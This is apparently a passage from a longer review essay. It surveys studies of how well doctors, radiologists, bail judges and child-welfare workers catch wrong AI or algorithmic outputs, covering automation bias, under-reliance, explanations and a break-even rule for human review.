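Doctors can now answer patients' online messages by editing drafts from a language model. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would correct problems planted in such drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment, which involved 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor received 18 messages with AI drafts and edited the drafts as if to send them. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, a doctor left two thirds of these four uncorrected, and only one of the 20 addressed the problems in all four.

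At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, so the result doesn't come from one unusually difficult message. Primary care doctors answer patients as part of their job, so these reviewers had the relevant expertise, but they may have lacked a reason to use it. In the accompanying survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 80% that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. A doctor has to think about what she would have written herself to notice that a reply leaves out a warning, and the drafts are meant to save her that work.

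Diagnosis is more demanding than editing because a doctor has to commit to her own answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctor's leading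 diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect because they include three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the doctors named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the errors.

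Qazi and colleagues attribute the fall to automation bias, but their comparison can't isolate it because both groups had access to AI. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT would have shown no automation bias, but would probably still have scored below a colleague with perfect advice. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune, but not whether the training helped.

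Other experiments indicate that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. The review also reports that correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. *From model failure to system harm* reports that in an older randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), a systematically biased AI cut the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points.

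Wrong AI ratings can also mislead radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. Without telling them, the team made 30% of the AI's ratings wrong but still plausible by shifting them one category on a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the AI's rating appeared before the radiologists had decided, they followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases (65 of 180). When it appeared after their own first reading, they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% (61 of 180).

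These figures differ by only four cases, so reading the scan unaided first hardly protected radiologists in this experiment. Pesapane's team suggests this common safeguard, and also suggests that radiologists document their first impression. The documentation may be more useful, because it would let someone else, such as the hospital's safety officer, count how often a radiologist abandons a right answer after seeing the AI's.

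### The effect of expertise

Reviewers with more medical knowledge catch more wrong AI outputs, but they still miss many. The clearest figures come from a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

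| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at the three levels of experience were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though they still erred in more than half of these cases. A hospital that compared its staff on ordinary cases, most of which a good tool gets right, might see little difference between them and so little reason to have a senior radiologist do the checking.

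The Milan experiment found the same pattern, but its evidence is much more limited. The least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered ratings they saw before deciding, and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists, so these percentages represent 25 cases and 18 cases. The gap is also smaller than the one Dratsch and colleagues found, possibly because the ratings were shifted by only one category, and even good radiologists can hesitate over a difference that small.

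Doctors with less expertise also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases using a language model's list of possible diagnoses. The less experienced doctors improved significantly, while the specialists did not improve. Most of the gain disappeared when the model's answers were biased, and having the model reason at greater length did not restore it. A study led by Susanne Gaube found a similar split with chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, internal medicine and emergency doctors read the images significantly better with annotated AI advice, while radiologists improved only slightly. That finding concerns correct advice, so it does not show which doctors would notice wrong advice.

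Both patterns probably occur because doctors who can't settle a case alone depend on the AI's advice. They gain a lot when it is right and have little other basis for a decision when it is wrong. This complicates Price's argument for letting clinics without specialists use AI, because their patients have the most to gain from it but their staff are the least able to tell when it has failed.

Specialists can also distrust advice simply because it is labelled as coming from an AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label. In signal detection terms, the label changed how much evidence they required before accepting the advice.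 It could not have helped them tell good advice from bad, because it was unrelated to the quality of the advice.

Expertise seems to protect best against AI errors when the doctor can reach a confident answer without the AI. The education review reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check independently. A false alarm, such as a calcification marked as blood, is often fairly easy to check. When the AI misses a bleed, it marks nothing for the radiologist to examine, so she finds the bleed only if she searches the whole scan as carefully as she would have without the tool. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* uses separate terms for uncritically accepting a machine's false alarms and its false reassurances. Medical knowledge should help more against false alarms, since catching a false reassurance also depends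 on whether the radiologist still searches the scan.

These experiments compare doctors with other doctors and health workers, not with technical monitors. The trend across experience levels suggests that someone without medical training would catch even fewer errors in individual cases, but that is an extrapolation.

### Explanations and warnings

Developers often try to help reviewers by showing what influenced the AI's answer. In the Milan experiment, one session added heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. The share of altered ratings that the radiologists followed fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI's rating came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. A heatmap can expose an error, for instance by highlighting normal tissue. However, the heatmap session came last, at least a month after the previous one, so part of the improvement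 could have come from practice with the task or with the AI. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced radiologists followed about one in six altered ratings.

Earlier results were less encouraging. In the study of 457 clinicians, image-based explanations did not significantly protect them from the biased AI. RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, reported on a 2024 experiment with chest X-rays that compared two kinds of explanation. Local explanations mark the part of the image behind the answer, and global ones show in general how the system reaches its answers. When the AI was wrong, doctors were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, said that local explanations led both radiologists and other doctors to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was accurate.

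Explanations in words may be riskier still. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays, some without explanations and some with one of three types. Explanations in words led them to rely on the AI too much. An explanation helps a reviewer detect errors only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. A heatmap sometimes does, but a language model can justify a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* called it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

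Warnings about reliability are an alternative to explanations. A follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from the judgements of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

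The cues made the doctors doubt particular recommendations, whereas a general warning would have made them more suspicious of sound advice too. But because the doctors saw the benchmark figure and the traffic lights together, we can't tell from the trial which of them worked. The lights are also a second opinion from three other AI systems, so if those systems make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green on a wrong answer. To check for this, someone would have to compare the colours with what later happened to patients, which is a job for a technical monitor with help from doctors.

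### Rejecting good advice

Trials with planted errors draw attention to doctors who trust AI too much, but doctors also reject correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Their 125 participants, from ten countries, included radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees. The task was the same as at the hospital in the CT example, deciding from a head CT whether the patient had a bleed. Each participant reviewed 50 cases in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan.

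Rejecting correct advice hurt the participants' performance more than accepting incorrect advice did, and it was associated with high uncertainty. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed, but they did not make reading faster. The participants' average age was 28.5, so the results apply more to doctors early in their careers than to senior radiologists.

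*Calibrating Reliance* found the same imbalance across six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy. More than 300 medical professionals gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then revise. Their average accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and ignoring useful advice was more common and more consequential than following bad advice. Doctors show a comparable pattern with language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

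These findings are consistent with the evidence of automation bias. A good tool is right far more often than it is wrong, so doctors have many more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. Suppose a tool reads 90 of 100 scans correctly. A radiologist who accepts half of its wrong answers and rejects a tenth of its right ones makes five errors of the first kind and nine of the second. She can make both kinds if she can't tell which answers are right.

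Doctors may also misjudge how much their own opinion should count. In a 2023 working paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz compared radiologists with an ideal reasoner who correctly combines the radiologist's information with the AI's. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two. If a blurred patch misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than the radiologist thinks. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign each case to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance.

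An example from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* shows how hard the radiologists' task is. A tool diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and doctors alone manage 80%. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two possible diagnoses and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The doctor and the tool will then disagree on 26% of patients, made up of 18% where the tool is right and 8% where the doctor is. If the doctor follows her own judgment in every disagreement, she will be wrong in more than two thirds of them, and the final accuracy will fall from 90% to 80%. If she could always tell which of them was right, it would rise to 98%.

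She can get some of that benefit by overriding the tool only when her own evidence makes her more than 90% sure. Before she looks at the scan, the odds are nine to one that the tool is right, so her evidence has to be stronger than that. A specialist who recognises a calcification at a glance may be 99% sure and should override. If she is 80% sure, she should defer, even though she would be right to act on the same opinion if she were working alone. Her expertise helps because it makes her nearly certain about some cases, but only if she knows which ones.

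The difficulty extends beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed experiments from over three years of research on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to In-Mind, when the AI is more capable than the person, joint decisions may be slightly better than the person's alone but tend to be less accurate than the AI's. Pairing doctors with AI could therefore help a hospital whose doctors would otherwise work unaided, but it makes no sense for a hospital that could safely use the tool alone.

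### The break-even rule

The radiologist who objected to 80% of wrong outputs would still have made a tool with a 5% error rate less accurate. A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how a reviewer who rarely overrides right outputs can still add more errors than she fixes. A tool produces 1,000 outputs, and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. The reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong outputs, nearly twice the rate in Biro's experiment, and wrongly overrides 5% of the right ones. She fixes 30 errors and leaves 20, but on average she also makes 47.5 of the 950 right outputs wrong. The total rises from 50 errors to 67.5.

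Let e and F again be the tool's error rate and the share of right outputs that she overrides, and let C be the share of wrong outputs that she corrects. The earlier condition for review to help then becomes a limit on wrongful overrides:

F < eC / (1 − e).

If the tool gets 5% of outputs wrong (e) and the doctor corrects 60% of those errors (C), she improves on the tool's accuracy only if she spoils less than 0.03 / 0.95, or about 3.2%, of its right outputs. In 1,000 outputs, she corrects 30 wrong ones, so she must spoil fewer than 30 of the 950 right ones. This limit falls as the tool improves.

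| Tool's error rate | Limit on wrongful overrides if she corrects 60% of errors | Limit if she corrects every error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

When a tool errs in 1% of cases, even a reviewer who corrects every error makes the results worse if she also overrides more than about 1% of the right outputs. A reviewer who helps can also start doing harm when a software update makes the tool more accurate. Suppose she corrects 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 4% of right ones. She improves the results if the tool errs in 10% of cases, but she makes them worse if an update cuts that to 5% and her rates stay the same.

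The rule is stricter when many diagnoses are possible. If only one is right, overriding it always introduces an error, but overriding a wrong diagnosis helps only if the doctor then finds the right one. A reviewer who objects to 60% of wrong diagnoses and replaces three quarters of those correctly fixes 45% of wrong diagnoses, so her C is 45% rather than 60%. At a 5% error rate, this lowers her limit from 3.2% to 2.4%.

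If a missed error does more harm than a needless override, the limit rises in proportion. The reviewer in the illustration does more good than harm if a missed error is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a needless override. A missed error may not be that much worse in the case of a suspicious lump, where a false alarm can lead to surgery.

Trials that report only how many planted errors doctors caught therefore can't show whether review helped overall. The doctors in Biro's study caught a third of the faulty drafts. With 4 in 18 drafts faulty, review would reduce the total number of faulty drafts if the doctors spoiled fewer than about 9.5% of the sound ones. If only 1% of drafts were faulty and doctors still caught a third of them, the limit would be about 0.3%.

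### From experiments to hospitals

Planted errors are much more common than a hospital would tolerate in a working tool. They made up 22% of the drafts in Biro's experiment, 30% of the ratings in Milan, 30% of the last 40 suggestions in Dratsch's study, and half of the recommendations in the altered arm of the trial in Pakistan. Pesapane's team says its results show that the bias exists and can change, but do not estimate how often it occurs in screening.

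It is less clear whether the high error rate in these experiments raises or lowers the catch rate. Doctors who see an error in every third case have reason to become suspicious, while those who see one a week may stop looking, which would make catch rates lower in practice than in the experiments. On the other hand, participants had little time to learn how reliable the tool was, and Dratsch and colleagues deliberately gave their participants a good first impression of it. A radiologist who had used such an unreliable tool for a month would probably trust it less.

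The balance between extra catches and extra false alarms also depends on how common abnormal scans are. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, 30 radiologists, emergency clinicians and radiographers from four NHS trusts read 150 head CTs, 98 of which showed critical abnormalities. With AI, the share of critical abnormalities they detected rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but the share of normal scans they correctly cleared fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. Each reader therefore caught about seven more abnormal scans and raised about three more false alarms. In a department where only 10% of scans are abnormal, the same changes would mean about seven more catches and 50 more false alarms per 1,000 scans. That could still be worthwhile, but staff would have to deal with about seven extra false alarms for each extra abnormal scan caught.

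Researchers also choose which errors to plant, and they tend to choose plausible ones, whereas real tools may fail in ways that doctors learn to recognise. *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists* (Del Gaizo, 2026) reports what radiologists in a national US network said about a tool that detects brain bleeds. They reported many false alarms, some of which they blamed on image artefacts, and trusted the tool only under certain conditions. A six-case experiment is too short to teach doctors that artefacts confuse a tool. A minority of the radiologists said that they had become less vigilant since using the tool, and the true number could be higher because people do not always notice their own lapses.

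Written cases also lack a patient. A doctor who doubts ChatGPT's diagnosis in a trial can't ask another question, examine the abdomen again or order a blood test, and she doesn't have to face the patient if she is wrong. In other ways the trials may have been easier than practice. Qazi's doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, without interruptions. The simulated primary care study was somewhat closer to practice, with an AI that made spoken suggestions while the doctor was still talking to the patient. Early suggestions might help her ask better questions, but they might also lead her to stop asking before she learns the fact that would have shown the AI was wrong.

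In these trials, as already noted, the doctor and the AI see the same written case, so the doctor has no facts the AI lacks. This is the most important limitation for deciding whether doctors or technical monitors should oversee AI. An override based on a new fact is more likely to be right than one based on a different reading of the same facts, so the trials probably underestimate what doctors contribute where context matters. The size of that contribution is largely unknown. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), a study of prostate cancer diagnosis with radiologists, notes that very few researchers have examined AI assistance in real clinical decisions by domain experts.

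Doctors are also sometimes more accurate than the AI. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini et al., 2026) compared AI software with radiology residents, who are still in specialist training, on emergency head CTs at a university hospital. The software missed a larger share of bleeds than the residents did and raised more false alarms. A resident there who disagreed with the software would usually have had good reason to trust her own judgement. At a hospital where the software performs better than the residents, overriding it in the same way would add errors. A hospital has to measure the tool's error rate on its own patients to know which advice to give its doctors.

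## How well judges and public officials catch wrong AI outputs

Radiologists who doubt an AI tool can often order another scan, but judges who doubt a risk score have no similar way to check it, because it forecasts what a defendant will do later. A judge who releases the defendant may eventually learn how he behaved, but if she keeps him in jail, nobody can learn what he would have done.

### How a risk score reaches a judge

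Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that some judges receive before deciding. The PSA applies a fixed formula to nine factors covering age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risks of a missed court date and a new crime, each on six levels, and flags a risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local considerations, such as the county's resources and tolerance for misconduct, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

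A judge can therefore reject the recommendation without disputing the forecast. For example, she may accept that a man has a one-in-five chance of missing court but think the risk is too small to justify bail.

Pretrial risk tools make plenty of errors for judges to catch. In their review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite an analysis of six such tools, including the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random defendant who goes on to offend or miss court than to one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

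Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's forecast as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). X is the recorded facts that both can use, such as past convictions. U is information that only the judge has, such as the defendant's remorse or gang tattoo. ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or aspects of the defendant's manner that have little to do with his risk. If the judge uses the recorded facts about as well as the tool does, her forecasts will be more accurate than the tool's only when U improves them more than ε worsens them.

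### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a tool recommends detention for 200 defendants and a judge releases 80 of them anyway. Police later arrest 16 of the 80, or 20%. Whether she chose the right 80 depends on how many of the other 120 would have been arrested if released, which her record can't show because they were detained. If the figure is 40%, she is good at identifying lower-risk defendants, but if it is 20%, she did no better than choosing at random.

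A judge's decisions about whom to release determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also distorts what she learns from experience. If a defendant commits a crime after release, she may see it in the news, but she has no way to see which defendants she detained needlessly, so the mistakes she hears about mostly push her towards caution. A bad outcome doesn't prove that her decision was wrong, either. If she releases ten people who each have a 10% risk of arrest, she should expect about one arrest, even though releasing all ten may have been right.

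Ben-Michael and colleagues get around the problem by randomising which hearings come with a PSA. Suppose there are 1,000 arrestees in each group, and 700 receive signature bonds and behave well when judges see the score, compared with 680 when judges don't. Random assignment makes the number who would behave well on a signature bond about the same in both groups, so the judges with the score set needless cash bail for about 20 fewer people. The researchers can also count misconduct among the people who received signature bonds, so they can estimate the difference in total errors between the groups without knowing either total.

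Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, study a city where courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone within a given range of risk scores, so their defendants' behavior shows roughly how everyone in that range would behave if released. The researchers use these estimates to calculate how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Matching the release rates is essential for separating a judge's ability to tell defendants apart (her sensitivity, in signal detection terms) from her strictness (her criterion), because a strict judge will see less misconduct even if she can't tell one defendant from another.

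### What judges' overrides achieve

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, a figure repeated in the abstract of the journal version. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. On average, overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

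The good judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They resembled the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in what other information they used and how much irrelevant events influenced them. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

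These results depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to stricter ones. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, including one that only sets bounds on the outcomes they couldn't estimate, and got similar answers.

The trial in Dane County seems to contradict them. Its interim data cover 943 hearings without the PSA and 948 with it.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
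|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the judge saw the recommendation, disagreement fell by less than a fifth, and decisions did not become more accurate. But the PSA would have done worse than the judge if the county had followed it automatically. Its error rate for missed court dates and violent crime was significantly higher than the judge's, whether or not the judge saw the score. According to the abstract, a large language model would also have done worse than the judge, though the paper dates from 2024 and newer models might do better.

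The difference between the two studies may come partly from how they count errors. The Dane County error rate gives needless cash bail the same weight as a missed offence, and it doesn't hold the release rate fixed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 arrestees would misbehave if released. Someone who releases everyone makes 200 errors. A formula that sets bail for 300 people, 90 of whom would have misbehaved, makes 320 errors, because it sets bail needlessly for 210 people and releases 110 who misbehave. The formula is better than chance at picking out people who would misbehave (30% of those given bail, against 20% of all arrestees), but it makes more errors because it is harsher. In hearings where the judge didn't see the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases and the judge set bail in 25.2%. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*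 (2020), also suggested that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county gives enough weight to preventing misconduct.

The Wisconsin judge may have corrected a badly set threshold, while most judges in the other city failed to improve on the ranking of defendants. A technical monitor could help set the threshold by showing the county how many people each option would affect. The county would still have to decide how much needless bail it will accept to prevent one offence.

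A recommendation can also change a decision without giving the judge new information about the defendant. Judges in Kentucky already had risk scores when they began receiving recommendations in June 2011, but only for cases below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous newsletter, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame. Judges who release a defendant on the tool's advice can cite that advice if the defendant offends, a defence they lose if they override it.

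*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier work by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also summarise a 2012 Maryland study by Bushway and others, in which human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but they were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

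### When an override serves another aim

A judge may depart from a risk score for reasons unrelated to risk. Virginia judges received scores predicting future offending when they sentenced people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed sentencing but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Judges deviated from the recommendations systematically, which suggested they had other objectives.

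Judges have many reasons to depart from a risk score in sentencing, even when the score is accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention deterrence and retribution, neither of which is a prediction of what the defendant will do. For example, a 19-year-old might get a higher risk score because young people reoffend more often, but a judge might shorten his sentence because she considers young people less blameworthy. If he reoffends, the score will have been right about his risk, but that doesn't make her sentence wrong. An analyst who counts her decision as a failed override assumes that the sentence should depend only on risk.

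This objection has less force at the bail stage. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider only information relevant to pretrial misconduct and prohibits them from pursuing other goals. The researchers also found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes, or only violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost. No legitimate aim justifies detaining a low-risk defendant because a different person committed a violent crime.

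The objection could also be used to excuse almost any override, since a judge can always say afterwards that she had a different aim. One remedy is to ask her for a short reason when she overrides the AI. If she writes that the defendant is less dangerous than his score suggests, an analyst can later check whether her predictions of this kind come true, at least for the people she releases. If she writes that the recommended sentence would be disproportionate, that is a moral and legal judgement, which an appeal court is better placed to review than an analyst.

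### The faulty child-welfare score

A fault in a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania let researchers study scores that were wrong by a known amount, which the court studies lack. Call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses family records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The tool forecasts the risk of another report and the risk that a child will be removed from home, and it displays the highest score for any child in the household. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still recommend against an investigation, but a supervisor had to approve.

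Some of the scores were wrong because database queries that ran during the call returned zeros for facts on file, such as a family's earlier contact with child services. The roles of adults in a case could also change later, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less. Most displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones. The researchers recalculated the scores with the right inputs and compared the workers' decisions with both versions.

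The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. They sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, but only 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. They were better at catching errors when a score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent on nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators, who never saw the scores, then opened cases for more than half of the under-scored families they visited, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. This makes it unlikely that the workers were just lucky.

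The workers responded more weakly to false flags. They declined to investigate 43% of the wrongly flagged reports, but also about a third of flagged reports overall. If each refusal counts as an objection, d′ is about 0.25, or slightly higher because the overall figure includes the wrong flags. It is low partly because some errors were too small for anyone to catch reliably, such as a score of 18 that should have been 17. A later regression analysis of the same case by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, again found that workers corrected most of the errors. It also found a slight automation bias when a supervisor had to approve closing the report.

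The workers may not have realised that the tool was broken. They heard the caller's account and had direct access to the family's records. A worker who formed her own opinion from those records would make a decision closer to the correct score even if she never looked at the displayed one. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access helped, and so did having learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well.

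### How long the fault lasted

Nobody has published the date the county found the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues say only that the county discovered it "some time after" the launch, and the wrong scores they studied date from August 2016 to December 2017. The fault may have lasted 17 months or longer, but the county could have known about it for part of that time. The county kept this first version of the tool until November 2018.

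Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes surveys of call workers in the tool's first months. Nearly three quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they did so frequently. Some told a supervisor or contacted technology staff. But more than 60% rarely or never searched the records further when a score was high. Some had already searched them. Others assumed they had no need to because the score already used the same data, but the fault had made that assumption unsafe.

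The county's account also suggests why its tests missed the problem. Before the launch, researchers checked the tool on historical cases, whose records were complete. The tool took some of its variables from the final data tables, but during a live call that information was still in temporary ones. A tool with this fault could pass every test on old cases and still read zeros on new ones. The county later admitted that its first quality checks were "not sufficient" and that the tool should have detected unusual data automatically.

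A technical monitor could have spotted such a fault without knowing anything about child neglect. The hotline received about 300 reports a week in 2017. Suppose 12% of families normally have a particular entry in their records, but the live system finds it for only 3%. The monitor would expect about 36 such families in a week, give or take six, but would see nine. She would then need someone who understood the database to explain the gap, and someone with authority to stop the tool or warn its users.

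The workers reduced the harm from wrong scores while the system kept producing them. If the county had acted on the scores automatically, every false flag would have led to an investigation, and many children scored too low would not have received one. But the workers' good decisions could also have made the fault harder to notice, because fewer families suffered visible harm. An office that judged the tool by the results of those decisions would have concluded that it was working well.

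The same staff's expertise didn't prevent a failure in late 2017. Short of people and facing more calls, they began sorting reports by apparent seriousness before running the score. Some reports they set aside turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. Frontline managers didn't report the change, and the county had no monitoring that would have detected it. The county says it was lucky to find out, and it now tracks how long each report waits for a score and a decision.

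Officials who decide independently of a tool also lose its benefit when it is right. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. The county randomly chose which teams received a risk score. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. Workers ignored middling scores and explained away those that contradicted their own judgment, often by pointing out that the tool relied too much on a family's past. Workers who treat scores this way are unlikely to make a bad decision because of a wrong score, but they will also rarely avoid one because of a correct score.

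### Comparison with medicine

The evidence from courts and child welfare suggests that the medical trials may underestimate experts by giving them only the facts the AI already has. The call workers and the best bail judges seem to have succeeded because they knew something the tool didn't. But most of the bail judges also had private information, and it made their decisions worse. A judge's access to the defendant is therefore a weak reason to have her oversee the AI unless she can tell which of her impressions are predictive.

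Seniority is a poorer guide to skill in court than in radiology, since years on the bench did not distinguish the good bail judges from the others. Feedback probably explains part of the difference, because radiologists can compare their readings with biopsies and later scans. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, write that call workers at Allegheny's child protection hotline did not normally learn what happened to the families, whether or not anyone investigated them. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool, so they have an interest in how people judge it, but this observation is about the hotline's procedures. Sending workers the results of investigations could help, though it would not show them what an investigation would have found in the cases they closed without one.

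Officials also appear less prone than doctors to simply accept the machine's recommendations. The Wisconsin judge rejected about a quarter of them, and more than a third of Allegheny's flagged reports never led to an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis, where a correct answer exists, while distrust of algorithms appears mostly in research on forecasting. Time may also matter, since Allegheny's workers typically spent 30 to 60 minutes on a report, more than twice as long as the doctors in the Pakistani trial had for each case. The events of late 2017 show, however, that a heavy workload can quickly remove that advantage.

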